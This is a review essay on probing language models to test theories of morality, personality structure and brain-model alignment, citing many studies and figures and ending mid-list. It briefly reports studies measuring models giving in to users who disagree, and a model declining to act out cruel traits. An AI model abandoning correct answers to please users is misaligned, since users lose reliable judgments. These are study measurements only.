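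The last two rows would be more informative, but they need human ratings of perceived harm for every item. They also need a harm direction built from something other than the care scenarios, because using those scenarios would assume that harm belongs to care. Even a clear result would mostly be about how people describe wrongs, not what causes their judgments.

Yu and colleagues cite brain imaging studies in which different moral concerns activate overlapping parts of the brain, while finer patterns of activity still distinguish them. These findings resemble the geometry in the OLMo models, and they haven't ended the dispute among psychologists.

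Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025) compare models with brains in *Emergent moral representations in large language models*. Yu and colleagues cite this preprint for the finding that the foundations are decodable, especially in the middle layers. Even a close match between a model and brain recordings would not settle which theory is right, because both theories allow brains to distinguish the foundations. Researchers would also need to test a harm-based prediction against the same recordings.

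### Probes that fail to transfer

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence against a single moral dimension, based on philosophical theories of ethics. Xu and colleagues studied six open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, using a benchmark with separate sets of scenarios for deontology (rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. For each set, they trained a probe to tell acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones, then tested it on the other four. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the deontology probe was right 67% of the time on virtue, but the commonsense probe was right only 51% of the time on justice, where guessing gives about 50%. They argue that such uneven transfer rules out a single dimension running from good to bad.

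A probe trained on one set of moral scenarios can fail on another even if the model uses the same direction for both, because a probe has a threshold as well as a direction. Suppose a model has a single good–bad dimension. In one set of scenarios, good acts score 1 and bad acts score −1, so a probe learns to divide them at 0. In a second set, written in a different style, every act scores 2 points higher, so good acts score 3 and bad acts score 1. The probe would classify every act in the second set as good. If half of them were bad, it would be right only half the time, even though the good acts still score higher than the bad ones.

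Reblitz-Richardson found a similar effect. Probes for loyalty and authority trained on short statements were close to chance at classifying longer dilemmas. But in matched pairs of texts, the same directions ranked the moral text above the neutral one over 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues could apply this paired comparison to the failure on justice.

Xu and colleagues later reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning. The probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones, so the probes were relying partly on how each set was written. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical judgments more accurate. Xu and colleagues report these problems and still regard the uneven transfer as robust. The transfer figures may well be robust, but if the probes partly detect the templates, the figures may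 reflect the benchmark as much as ethics.

### What the shared part responds to

If moral concepts share something inside a model, supporters of harm-based morality would expect it to be harm. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, provide the best evidence on what else it might be. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The difference was moral in some pairs, concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence in others, and was purely descriptive in the rest. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and 227 of them passed.

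The researchers used these pairs to test attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. In each of 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they had already picked out ten heads that affected moral answers. To find them, they used a separate, earlier set of 73 moral pairs, copying a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measuring how far the model's answer moved.

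These heads were not specific to morality. When the prompt contained the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, so they mattered slightly less for moral pairs. Removing their output reduced the model's preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter in both cases. Without "morally", they also mattered just as much for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person.

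A general sense of better and worse seems a more likely explanation of this last result than harm does. The result suggests that the heads respond to people's welfare, which might encourage a supporter of harm-based morality. But dyadic morality requires an agent who causes the damage, and the heads also handled judgments about ugly murals and unjustified conclusions, which have no obvious victim. If the component that the six foundations share in the OLMo models is also a general sense of better and worse, it provides no particular support for harm. We can't be sure that it is, because Liga and colleagues studied different models and looked at how they reach a verdict, whereas Reblitz-Richardson averaged activations over whole sentences.

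When asked which standard applied to a phrase, the models favoured the human raters' answer 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction for moral words weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, and weakened other preferences less or not at all. So a category can be easy to read from a model and still contribute only a little to its judgments. The same may be true of the individual foundations, which Liga and colleagues didn't compare with one another.

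### Opposites and typical cases

All of this assumes that a direction labelled "care" or "authority" runs from bad to good, or at least from neutral to wrong. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested whether models distinguish the two ends. They drew on prototype theory, which holds that people understand a category through its central examples and see other cases as more or less typical. For instance, murder is a very typical harm, and a slap is less typical.

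The study used 16,135 everyday actions that people had judged and assigned to moral foundations, and ran them through 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. For each foundation, it averaged the activations for the most typical virtues and, separately, for the most typical vices, after subtracting the average for all actions. If a model represents virtues and vices as opposites, the cosine similarity between the two averages should be negative.

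| Pair | Average cosine | Models with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

In most of the models, then, typical cases of respecting authority and of defying it lie close together. Both probably involve parents, bosses and police officers, so the activations may mostly reflect that shared subject. This overlap fits neither theory well. If one good–bad dimension dominated the activations, it should separate the virtues from the vices in all five pairs, but two pairs overlap, including the one most important to a harm-based theory. A model that places authority next to subversion also isn't representing a moral foundation in quite the sense that psychologists intend, even if a probe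 can detect it perfectly.

Li and colleagues also checked whether more typical actions lie closer to the centre of their category. At the best layer for each model and category, the rank correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. They conclude that models preserve human moral categories only weakly. However, only one person rated each action, and noise in those ratings may have lowered the correlations. Their measure of typicality also combines how strongly someone judged an action with how many people would supposedly agree. This is closer to the strength of a moral judgment than to typicality as prototype theory defines it.

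The correlations were about 0.10 higher for vices than for virtues, which suggests that models track how bad an act is somewhat better than how good it is. According to dyadic morality, how bad an act seems depends on how much harm people see in it, even when the offence is disloyalty or degradation. The study didn't test whether perceived harm predicts the models' activations better than the foundation labels do, but researchers could test this by collecting harm ratings for the same actions.

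## Personality: does the match go beyond the meanings of trait words?

Psychologists argued over whether personality ratings describe people or only words long before language models existed. Suppose a camp counsellor remembers that a boy talked a lot and also rates him as loud. The boy may have been loud, or the counsellor may have assumed it because "talkative" and "loud" are close in meaning. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued in 1979 and 1980 that such assumptions are common. Their systematic distortion hypothesis holds that when people rate others from memory, the correlations among the ratings partly reflect which words seem alike, not which behaviours go together.

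A match between a model and human ratings raises the same doubt, since both could follow word meanings without showing how people's behaviour varies.

### Ratings, records and word meanings

Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe and then criticize Shweder and D'Andrade's evidence. The evidence came from seven studies in which observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. One table showed correlations among the recorded behaviours, another showed correlations among the ratings, and a third contained judgments of how similar the behaviour categories were in meaning.

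| Tables compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and word meanings | 0.75 |
| Recorded behaviour and word meanings | 0.26 |
| Ratings and recorded behaviour | 0.25 |

One of the older datasets, from 1931, covered 30 boys at a summer camp. In the day-to-day records, how loudly a boy expressed delight or disapproval had almost no relation to how much he talked at the table (a correlation of 0.08), but in the later ratings the correlation was 0.92.

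A partial correlation estimates how much ratings and behaviour have in common beyond word meanings. With R for ratings, B for behaviour and M for meanings, it is

(r_RB − r_RM × r_BM) / √((1 − r_RM²)(1 − r_BM²))

The averages above give 0.09, so on these figures the ratings carried almost no information about which behaviours went together beyond what could be predicted from the meanings of the words. This is a rough estimate because it combines averages from seven studies.

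In 1979, Block, Weiss and Thorne argued that the problem was in the records. They said that the definitions of the behaviours could lower the correlations, and that counting acts is a poor way to measure complex traits. Shweder and D'Andrade called this true but irrelevant, because they needed something simple and observable to compare memory with.

Romer and Revelle identified a more specific problem. Observers usually ticked only the category that best described an act, so an act they recorded as dominant could not also count as extraverted. Suppose eight categories lie around a circle, and an observer sees one act of each kind. If the observer ticks one category per act, every pair of categories correlates at −1/7, even neighbours such as dominant and extraverted. If the observer instead scores each act on all eight categories, from 2 for the best description down to −2 for its opposite,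 neighbours correlate at 0.67.

They tested this on eight graduate students, who read 32 sentences about imaginary people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students picked one category for each sentence, and four rated each sentence on every category. All eight later rated the people from memory. For the students who picked one category, the correlations between categories in their first codings correlated at only 0.45 with those in their later ratings, much as in the older studies. For those who rated every category, the figure was 0.91, and word meanings predicted the first codings slightly better than the later ratings (0.71 against 0.63).

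So a crude recording method can produce the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade found. But because the sentences contained trait words, careful coding was bound to reflect word meanings. The experiment couldn't show whether real behaviour has the structure found in ratings. Romer and Revelle also argue that agreement with word meanings can be a good sign, since people who use "friendly" and "warm" correctly will apply both to many of the same acts.

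In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade argue that the type of word matters, because verbs describe what someone did in a situation, while adjectives describe the person and depend more on similarity of meaning. In *In search of explanations*, Krahé and Semin again defend similarity of meaning as the simpler explanation of personality judgments.

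### Where correlations can come from

Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, list five reasons why judgments on two attributes may correlate. Most of these could also affect a model trained on human writing.

| Reason | Example | Could it affect a model's activations? |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause | A brain injury causes both headaches and dizziness | Yes, if writers mention both |
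| One characteristic causes another | Someone who gets into fights keeps losing jobs | Yes, if writers mention both |
| Shared meaning | "Punctual" and "reliable" both describe someone who arrives on time | Yes |
| Liking or disliking | People call a friend joyful and a rival jealous | Yes, since writers have favourites too |
| Response style | One rater tends to agree with every statement | Only if ratings enter the training or the test |

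Only the first two reasons concern characteristics that really go together in people. Liking alone can produce a large correlation. If liking has a weight of 0.7 in judgments of both kindness and intelligence, the judgments will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even if kind people are no more intelligent than others.

### The map of traits in Qwen

The largest comparison between a model's trait directions and human impressions, by Geng and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.765 over 385 trait scales in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They told the model to play a character "known for being" cunning, for instance, and gave it situations that didn't mention the trait. For each end of a scale, the model wrote up to 150 short responses describing what the character would do. The researchers kept the responses that another model judged to express the trait strongly, and used the difference of means between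 the two ends as the trait's direction. The directions therefore come from descriptions of behaviour rather than from trait words alone, although the trait word was in the prompt.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether near-synonyms explained the match. They linked any two scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more in either direction, and removed every pair within the same linked group. The correlation over the remaining 58,623 pairs was 0.708. Some of this small drop may come from removing the strongest human correlations, which narrows their range. But words like "kind" and "patient" are related in meaning without being near-synonyms, and many such pairs remain.

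A stronger control would be to ask people how similar the words are in meaning, then control for their answers using the partial correlation above. The result would depend on how strongly similarity of meaning correlates with the model's table and with the human ratings. If both correlations were 0.80, the partial correlation between the table and the ratings would be 0.35, but if both were 0.87, it would be only 0.03.

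Leaving trait words out of the prompts is another way to separate the explanations. Geng and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on the 220 traits for which all three worked.

| What the prompt names | Correlation with human impressions |
|---|---|
| The trait only | 0.635 |
| The character only | 0.707 |
| Both | 0.775 |

The middle result suggests that the match goes beyond trait words, because those prompts contained none. However, the researchers chose the characters using the same human ratings that they later compared with the model. For each scale, they took the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters. If people rate the same characters as cunning and manipulative, the model plays much the same characters for both traits, and the two directions will be similar whatever the model has learned about those traits. In the full set, 877 characters filled 3,850 places, so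 each appeared more than four times on average.

Naming only the trait avoids this overlap, so 0.635 is the less confounded figure, but it reintroduces the trait words. It also leaves out some unpleasant traits. Of 54 scales with one harmful end, 18 had too few usable responses at that end, because the model tended not to act out cruelty or dishonesty without a character to play. A better test would leave out the trait words and give each scale characters that no other scale uses.

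The overlap doesn't fully explain the match found when both were named. Directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595, whereas correlations between directions for randomly chosen different traits averaged about zero. But those prompts also named the trait, so the agreement may come partly from the trait word itself.

Dialogue is a further test, because people rarely name their own traits when they speak. Geng and colleagues ran the quoted lines of 256 other characters through the model and measured how far the activations lay along each trait direction. Over all 385 scales, these profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings of the same characters. The activations evidently contained some information about personality, even though the lines had almost no trait words.

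Some of that agreement may not be specific to the character. If most characters in popular fiction are brave and interesting, one standard profile will partly match nearly all of them. The researchers shuffled the trait labels to test for chance, which doesn't rule this out, but comparing each character's lines with other characters' ratings would. The model might also recognize famous lines and draw on what fans have written about the speaker. In about 7% of cases on the better-matched scales, the correlation was negative, often because a character's speech was misleading. For example, Little John's blunt lines made him look cold, but people rated him as a warm companion.

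### Impressions of people who don't exist

The human ratings are highly reproducible. When Geng and colleagues randomly split the rating sessions in half, the two tables of trait relations correlated at 0.998. This shows that raters share an impression of the characters, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the impression is accurate. It is hard to say what accuracy would mean for fictional characters, because writers invent everything they do. We therefore can't compare the ratings with independent records of behaviour, as psychologists did for the boys at the summer camp.

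Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is "latent in language". They suggest that any capable system could learn it from how people describe and anticipate one another, so it may not be unique to human minds. Their conclusion about language is reasonable, although stories convey more than the meanings of words. A model could learn from plots that ambitious characters betray their friends, even if "ambitious" and "disloyal" were unrelated in meaning. Their suggestion about other systems goes beyond the evidence, since the study covers only one model.

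In a harder test, researchers would record real people's behaviour as it happened and rate each act on every scale, to avoid the problem Romer and Revelle identified. If a model's trait map predicted which behaviours went together after controlling for word meanings, it would match how people behave as well as what trait words mean. Even a modest correlation in this test would be better evidence of that than a high correlation with impressions of characters.

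An old experiment suggests a simpler check on vocabulary. In *Words, People, and Implicit Personality Theory*, De Soto, Hamilton and Taylor (1985) paired words that describe both people and things, such as "warm", "soft" and "bright", with either people's names or nonsense syllables. Researchers could compare a model's directions for "warm" and "soft" in sentences about people and in sentences about blankets. If the directions were arranged differently in the two contexts, the model's map of personality would reflect something more specific than general word similarity.

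### Two axes or five factors

The first principal component of Qwen's trait directions accounts for 37% of their variation and separates knowledgeable, precise and diligent from ignorant, vague and lazy. Scales such as warm–cold, cruel–kind and joyful–miserable dominate the second, which accounts for 22%. No other component reaches 10%. These results seem to fit warmth and competence better than the Big Five, though Geng and colleagues don't compare how well the two theories fit.

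Two components could easily dominate even if the Big Five are correct. Suppose the Big Five describe the traits perfectly, but agreeableness, extraversion and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) correlate at 0.5 with one another, as do openness and conscientiousness, with no correlation between the two groups. The first component would then account for 40% of the variation in the five scores, the second for 30%, and the other three for 10% each. The two large components would resemble warmth and competence.

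The study's effective dimensionality of 5.16 doesn't support the Big Five. This figure is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of variation. The first two components alone would give 1 / (0.37² + 0.22²), or about 5.4, so its closeness to five is a coincidence. The number of components needed to cover 90% of the variation is more relevant. It is 21, and neither theory describes most of them.

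Differences in writing style may also explain why the competence component is so large. Some of its strongest scales, such as vague–precise and small vocabulary–big vocabulary, describe how a character talks, and the activations come from text that the model wrote in character. Much of the match with human impressions doesn't depend on this component, though. When Geng and colleagues removed it from every direction, the correlation fell from 0.765 to 0.61.

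Kim, Young and Anzellotti (2022) cite a 2018 brain imaging study that put such theories in a common framework, even though psychologists had developed them to explain different things. Researchers could do something similar with Qwen. They could use separate human ratings to place each of the 385 scales on the Big Five and on the two axes, predict the similarities from each set of dimensions, and test both sets of predictions on traits left out of the fitting.

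### How the Big Five can come out of the design

A different method gave the opposite impression. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) gave 208 personal stories to open-weight models with at least 8 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each of 100 adjectives as a description of the story's writer. Five components accounted for 74.3% of the variation in these probabilities, and Suh and colleagues matched them one to one with the Big Five traits.

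But the Big Five were already in the materials. The 100 adjectives come from a 1992 list that a psychologist compiled to mark the five factors. GPT-4 wrote the stories from prompts that specified a high or low level of each Big Five trait, in all 32 combinations. If a model simply detects those instructed traits, its score for adjective j after story i will be roughly

xᵢⱼ ≈ sᵢ₁aⱼ₁ + sᵢ₂aⱼ₂ + … + sᵢ₅aⱼ₅

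where sᵢₖ is +1 or −1 for the level of trait k in the prompt, and aⱼₖ is how strongly the adjective expresses that trait. A table of this form has at most five components, apart from noise. Stories written to the six HEXACO factors, with adjectives to match, would probably have given six.

The components also match individual factors less closely than the one-to-one account suggests. The adjective with the largest positive weight on the "extraversion" component is "careless", ahead of "energetic". On the "openness" component, none of the ten adjectives with the largest positive weights describes openness, although "creative" and "imaginative" have some of the most negative weights.

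The study is better evidence that models can infer personality from behaviour. It used stories that had been filtered to remove any containing explicit trait words. Even so, in a base model with 70 billion parameters, the signs of the five components matched the instructed trait levels 79% of the time on average.

Choices about method and traits go a long way towards explaining why studies find different numbers of factors.

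| Study | Trait terms | What the researchers varied | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Condon | 435 adjectives from personality research | The adjective in a fixed sentence | Three, close to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness |
| Suh and colleagues | 100 adjectives that mark the Big Five | Stories written to Big Five profiles | Five |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 crowd-sourced scales | Characters that the model played | Two |

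The result also depends on how the activations are analyzed. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then found directions in the model's activations that predicted the scores. The directions for different traits overlapped little, and they also separated adjectives typical of each trait's two ends. But at the last word of the prompt, the directions along which the activations varied most were nearly perpendicular to the ones that predicted the scores.

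Geng and colleagues found the reverse, that personality dominated the largest components. This is probably because they had subtracted one end of each trait from the other before looking for components, which removes much of the variation in topic and wording. Researchers could therefore find that personality dominates a model's activations or barely appears in them, depending on what they subtract first.

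### Describing a personality and having one

None of this shows that a model has a personality. To find out whether the Big Five describe models themselves, researchers need to look at how models differ and whether those differences affect how the models behave.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. The five factors didn't appear either, because four of the traits had correlations of at least 0.92 and formed a single factor. Comparisons with base models suggested that later training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. The single factor could arise because models differ mainly in how strongly they give desirable answers, which would make kindness, diligence and calmness rise together.

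These results don't contradict the map of traits in Qwen, because the map describes how one model relates traits to one another, while Zierahn and colleagues measured differences among models' answers about themselves. In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues also checked models' responses to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality, and found that the responses did not fully meet any of them.

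Someone might object that models may have seen questionnaire items in training, so researchers should study their behaviour instead. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers predicted their behaviour. It gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the trait map study, tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game about risk and a test of whether a model abandoned its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

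The smaller Qwen and Llama models did no better than chance. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters did better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction, so the gap may narrow in larger models. Prompts also affected answers and behaviour differently. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to users.

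Instruction tuning nevertheless made the models' self-descriptions more coherent. Tuned models that rated themselves as conscientious, for instance, also tended to claim more self-control, as people do. Shweder and D'Andrade found a similar pattern, in which traits went together in descriptions but not in behaviour. Romer and Revelle's reply may apply here too, since one card game is a crude measure of risk-taking and may not mean the same thing to a model as to a person.

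In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) took real questions from users and measured how likely eight open-weight models were to give answers that people had linked to particular traits. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly (average correlation 0.77), but their rankings correlated at only 0.26 and 0.11 with those based on answers to users. Grouping items by trait explained between 15% and 79% of the variation in a model's scores on the longer questionnaire. For answers to users, it explained under 4% in every model, about what random grouping would give.

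Song and colleagues think this is because questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so a model can answer them consistently without behaving that way elsewhere. But their comparison may exaggerate the gap. The probability of an answer also depends on its length and wording, which could hide a real tendency to express a trait. Correlations based on a ranking of only five traits are also unstable, and these ranged from −0.80 to 0.90 across individual models.

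*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that changing a model's role or style of expression considerably shifts the Big Five profile it displays, even when the prompt specifies the same personality. People also behave differently at work and at home, but we usually expect some of their traits to carry over.

Frising and Balcells also steered their Llama model along the extraversion direction and asked it to choose the five statements that best described it from a list of ten, half of them extraverted and half introverted. Steering reliably changed its choices. But five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire they had used to find the direction, and the effect was much weaker when the model wrote freely or had other context in the prompt.

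## Brain data: does a higher prediction score identify the better account?

For more than a decade, neuroscientists have ranked computer models of the brain by how well the models' activations predict brain recordings, and have treated the highest-scoring model as the best account of what the brain does. Several teams have tested whether these rankings are reliable, sometimes by applying the same method to systems whose workings they already knew. Their results also matter for comparisons of psychological theories inside language models, because those comparisons have had little testing of this kind.

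Brain-score studies test a language model as a hypothesis about the brain, so a perfectly reliable score would be evidence about brains. Studies that compare psychological theories instead test the theories against data from a language model. Even if such a comparison were perfectly reliable, it would be evidence about the language model, and we would need a further argument to draw conclusions about people.

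### How brain scores work

People read or listen to sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. Researchers run the same sentences through a language model and record its activations. For each small region of the brain, they fit a regression that predicts the response from the activations x₁ to xₖ at one layer:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

They choose the weights w using most of the sentences, then use them to predict the responses to the remaining sentences. Noise in the recordings would keep even a perfect model from reaching a correlation of 1, so they estimate the highest correlation that the noise allows, called the ceiling, and divide by it:

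brain score = correlation on held-out sentences / ceiling

The best-known study of this kind for language is *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which scored 43 models on three datasets. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In the second, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 sentences one word at a time. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. The best model overall was GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word. It scored close to 100% on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories.

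The ceilings were low, with correlations of 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the sentences, so even a model that scored 100% on the passages would predict only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

Schrimpf and colleagues compared language models and found that those better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality, was unrelated to brain scores. They took this as strong evidence for their main conclusion, that the brain's language system is also optimized for prediction. They also found that an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, scored about 51% on average, and suggested that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is itself somewhat brain-like. They accepted that all these models are wrong in some respects, but argued that consistent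 trends across many models can show which properties matter.

### A baseline with no words in it

Testing on held-out sentences can rule out memorization only if those sentences are separate enough from the training ones. Schrimpf and colleagues divided the sentences at random, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both the training and test sets. Brain responses close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A model can therefore score well just by having similar activations for sentences from the same passage.

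In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that encodes only each sentence's place in its passage or story. It uses a long list of numbers with one slot per sentence, and blurs each sentence's value slightly into the neighbouring slots. The second sentence of a four-sentence passage might be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0), with zeros for every other passage. The baseline contains no information about the words, but with random splits it outscored GPT2-XL on the passages. It accounted for 82% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one of the passage dataset's two experiments, and 63% in the other. On the stories, it explained over 100 times as much variation as GPT2-XL.

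When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the baseline could no longer predict anything. GPT2-XL still did better than chance on the passages, but its middle layers now scored best, whereas random splits had favoured the early and late layers. The layer scores from the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments, so the random splits had nearly reversed the ranking of the layers.

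The same team extended this work to 45 models, as Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) report in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, three of the original findings disappeared:

- Models that use only the preceding words no longer consistently outscored models that also use the words that follow.
- Models that did well on one dataset didn't reliably do well on another.
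- Among models that take context into account, skill at predicting the next word was no longer related to brain scores.

The last relationship was still significant when the researchers included two older methods, word2vec and GloVe, which ignore context. Both predicted words and brain responses poorly, and two points far from the rest can produce a correlation by themselves.

The ranking also depended on how researchers summarized a sentence's activations. When they took the activations at the last word or word fragment, models that use only preceding words significantly outscored models that use the words on both sides in 51% of comparisons on the passages. When they averaged or summed the activations over the whole sentence, the preceding-word models significantly outscored the others in fewer than 10% of comparisons.

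### Sentence length, position and single words

GPT2-XL still predicted responses to the passages with proper splits, so Feghhi and colleagues tried to find out what it was picking up. They started with very simple features of the text, added more complex ones, and measured how much of what GPT2-XL explained was already covered:

share covered = 1 − (R²(simple + model) − R²(simple)) / R²(model)

Here R² is the share of variation in held-out recordings that a set of features explains. If the model alone explains 4%, the simple features explain 3%, and the two together explain 5%, the simple features account for half of what the model explains.

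| Features | Share covered, experiment 1 | Share covered, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also a fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also which sense of each word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Most of GPT2-XL's success on this dataset therefore overlaps with features that ignore context. For the untrained version, sentence length and position alone covered 98.4% and 100% of that success. Feghhi and colleagues explain why a random network carries this information. Its activations for each word are slightly positive on average, so summing them over a sentence gives longer sentences larger totals. GPT2-XL also adds a fixed pattern of numbers for each position in the text, which makes sentences at the same point in different passages look alike. Together, these explain the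 untrained model's score without assuming that transformers are brain-like.

In the dataset recorded with electrodes, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82% of what GPT2-XL explained, but this overlap doesn't show which feature the brain responds to. Readers also build up a sentence's meaning as they go, and earlier research on the same recordings had linked rising activity to that process. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the brain responses reflect position, the accumulating meaning, or both. They also warn that noise and small samples may disadvantage large models relative to simple features.

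### What researchers who use brain scores reply

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who uses these methods, reviewed a 2025 draft of the larger reanalysis in *Open reviews* (2025), on his website. He called it "unequivocally correct" about certain errors in earlier work, but worried that readers would dismiss a whole research programme because of one group of papers. He checked selected studies from several labs and found that they had kept training and test material properly separate. Similarly, Hadidi and colleagues later found random splits in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets.

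Nastase also argues that the three datasets are small and unusual. One kept a single brain image for each sentence, and none had more than ten participants. Other researchers have found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in larger samples. One study used fMRI recordings from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95. Hadidi and colleagues agree that evidence from other datasets leans towards such a link, but they note that in that larger study, brain scores could stop tracking next-word prediction as training continued.

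Other findings suggest that the fit isn't only an artefact. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that the correlations appear only for models trained on human language and depend on the models having information about word position. Parra sees the results as strengthening earlier research, but a critic could cite the dependence on word position as a sign that position matters more than meaning.

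Even a real link between next-word prediction and brain scores wouldn't show that the brain is optimized for prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) proposes that models discover features useful for many purposes when they learn to predict words. A brain could use the same features without learning them through prediction. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages, but a measure of how predictable the words were did not reproduce the pattern of brain scores across the models' layers. The paper concludes that the fit is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about shared computation.

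### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows which model of the brain is right, so brain recordings can't show how often the best-scoring model is the right one. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, therefore replaced the brain with one of six artificial image-recognition networks, each with a different, known design. They then checked whether a network of the same design, usually trained from a different random start, would predict the stand-in's activations best. Conditions were much more favorable than in real experiments, because the activations contained no noise and the right design was always among the candidates.

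Regression identified the right design for most layers but the wrong one for several layers in three of the networks. For example, some layers of ResNet18 scored as most similar to those of CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. ResNet18 has none, so a neuroscientist using these scores would have wrongly concluded that the system relied on feedback.

Han and colleagues also tried a measure closely related to comparing similarity matrices. It gave the right design the highest score in every network they tested, although some wrong designs scored nearly as high.

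Both methods did worse on the broader question of whether a network is a transformer or a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. The researchers compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, leaving out any network with the same exact design as the target. The difference between the two types was not significant for 10 of the targets' layers with regression and for 15 with the similarity measure. Networks of the same type varied so much that the answer could depend on which ones a researcher tested.

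The study also compared networks with recordings from the macaque visual cortex. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, predicted the recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. This measure implies that the macaque visual cortex is about as similar to AlexNet as a second AlexNet is, which is implausible.

Later studies have reached similar conclusions with other kinds of data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgments from each model and found that the best-fitting model wasn't always the one that had produced them. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit. An automated search found models that were extremely accurate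 on held-out data of the usual kind but failed on new kinds of stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. Giving the search information about the fish's wiring helped it recover the real mechanism.

### Removing the fit, and tightening the controls

Researchers can also change a model's brain score and see what else changes. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained three language models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters, to become worse at predicting brain activity. They added a component that predicted fMRI recordings from a model's activations, then trained the model to make those predictions less accurate while continuing its ordinary training on text. They trained control models the same way, but with the fMRI recordings in scrambled order.

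Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models that did not differ significantly in how well they predicted words. The models with reduced brain scores did worse on a collection of more than 200 linguistic tests, so they had lost some language ability. The results were weaker for GPT-2, where the difference narrowly missed significance on one fMRI dataset and was inconsistent on the other.

The paper concludes that models need brain alignment for linguistic competence. A more modest explanation is that the activations that predict brain responses also carry information about grammar and meaning, so removing them removes some of that information too. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that brain scores reflect only length and position. It also makes it less clear that next-word prediction drives brain scores, since models that predicted words about equally well had quite different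 scores.

The strictest recent reanalysis is Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. To pass, a model had to meet four main requirements:

1. Predict held-out recordings better than simple features and better than the strongest of a set of controls.
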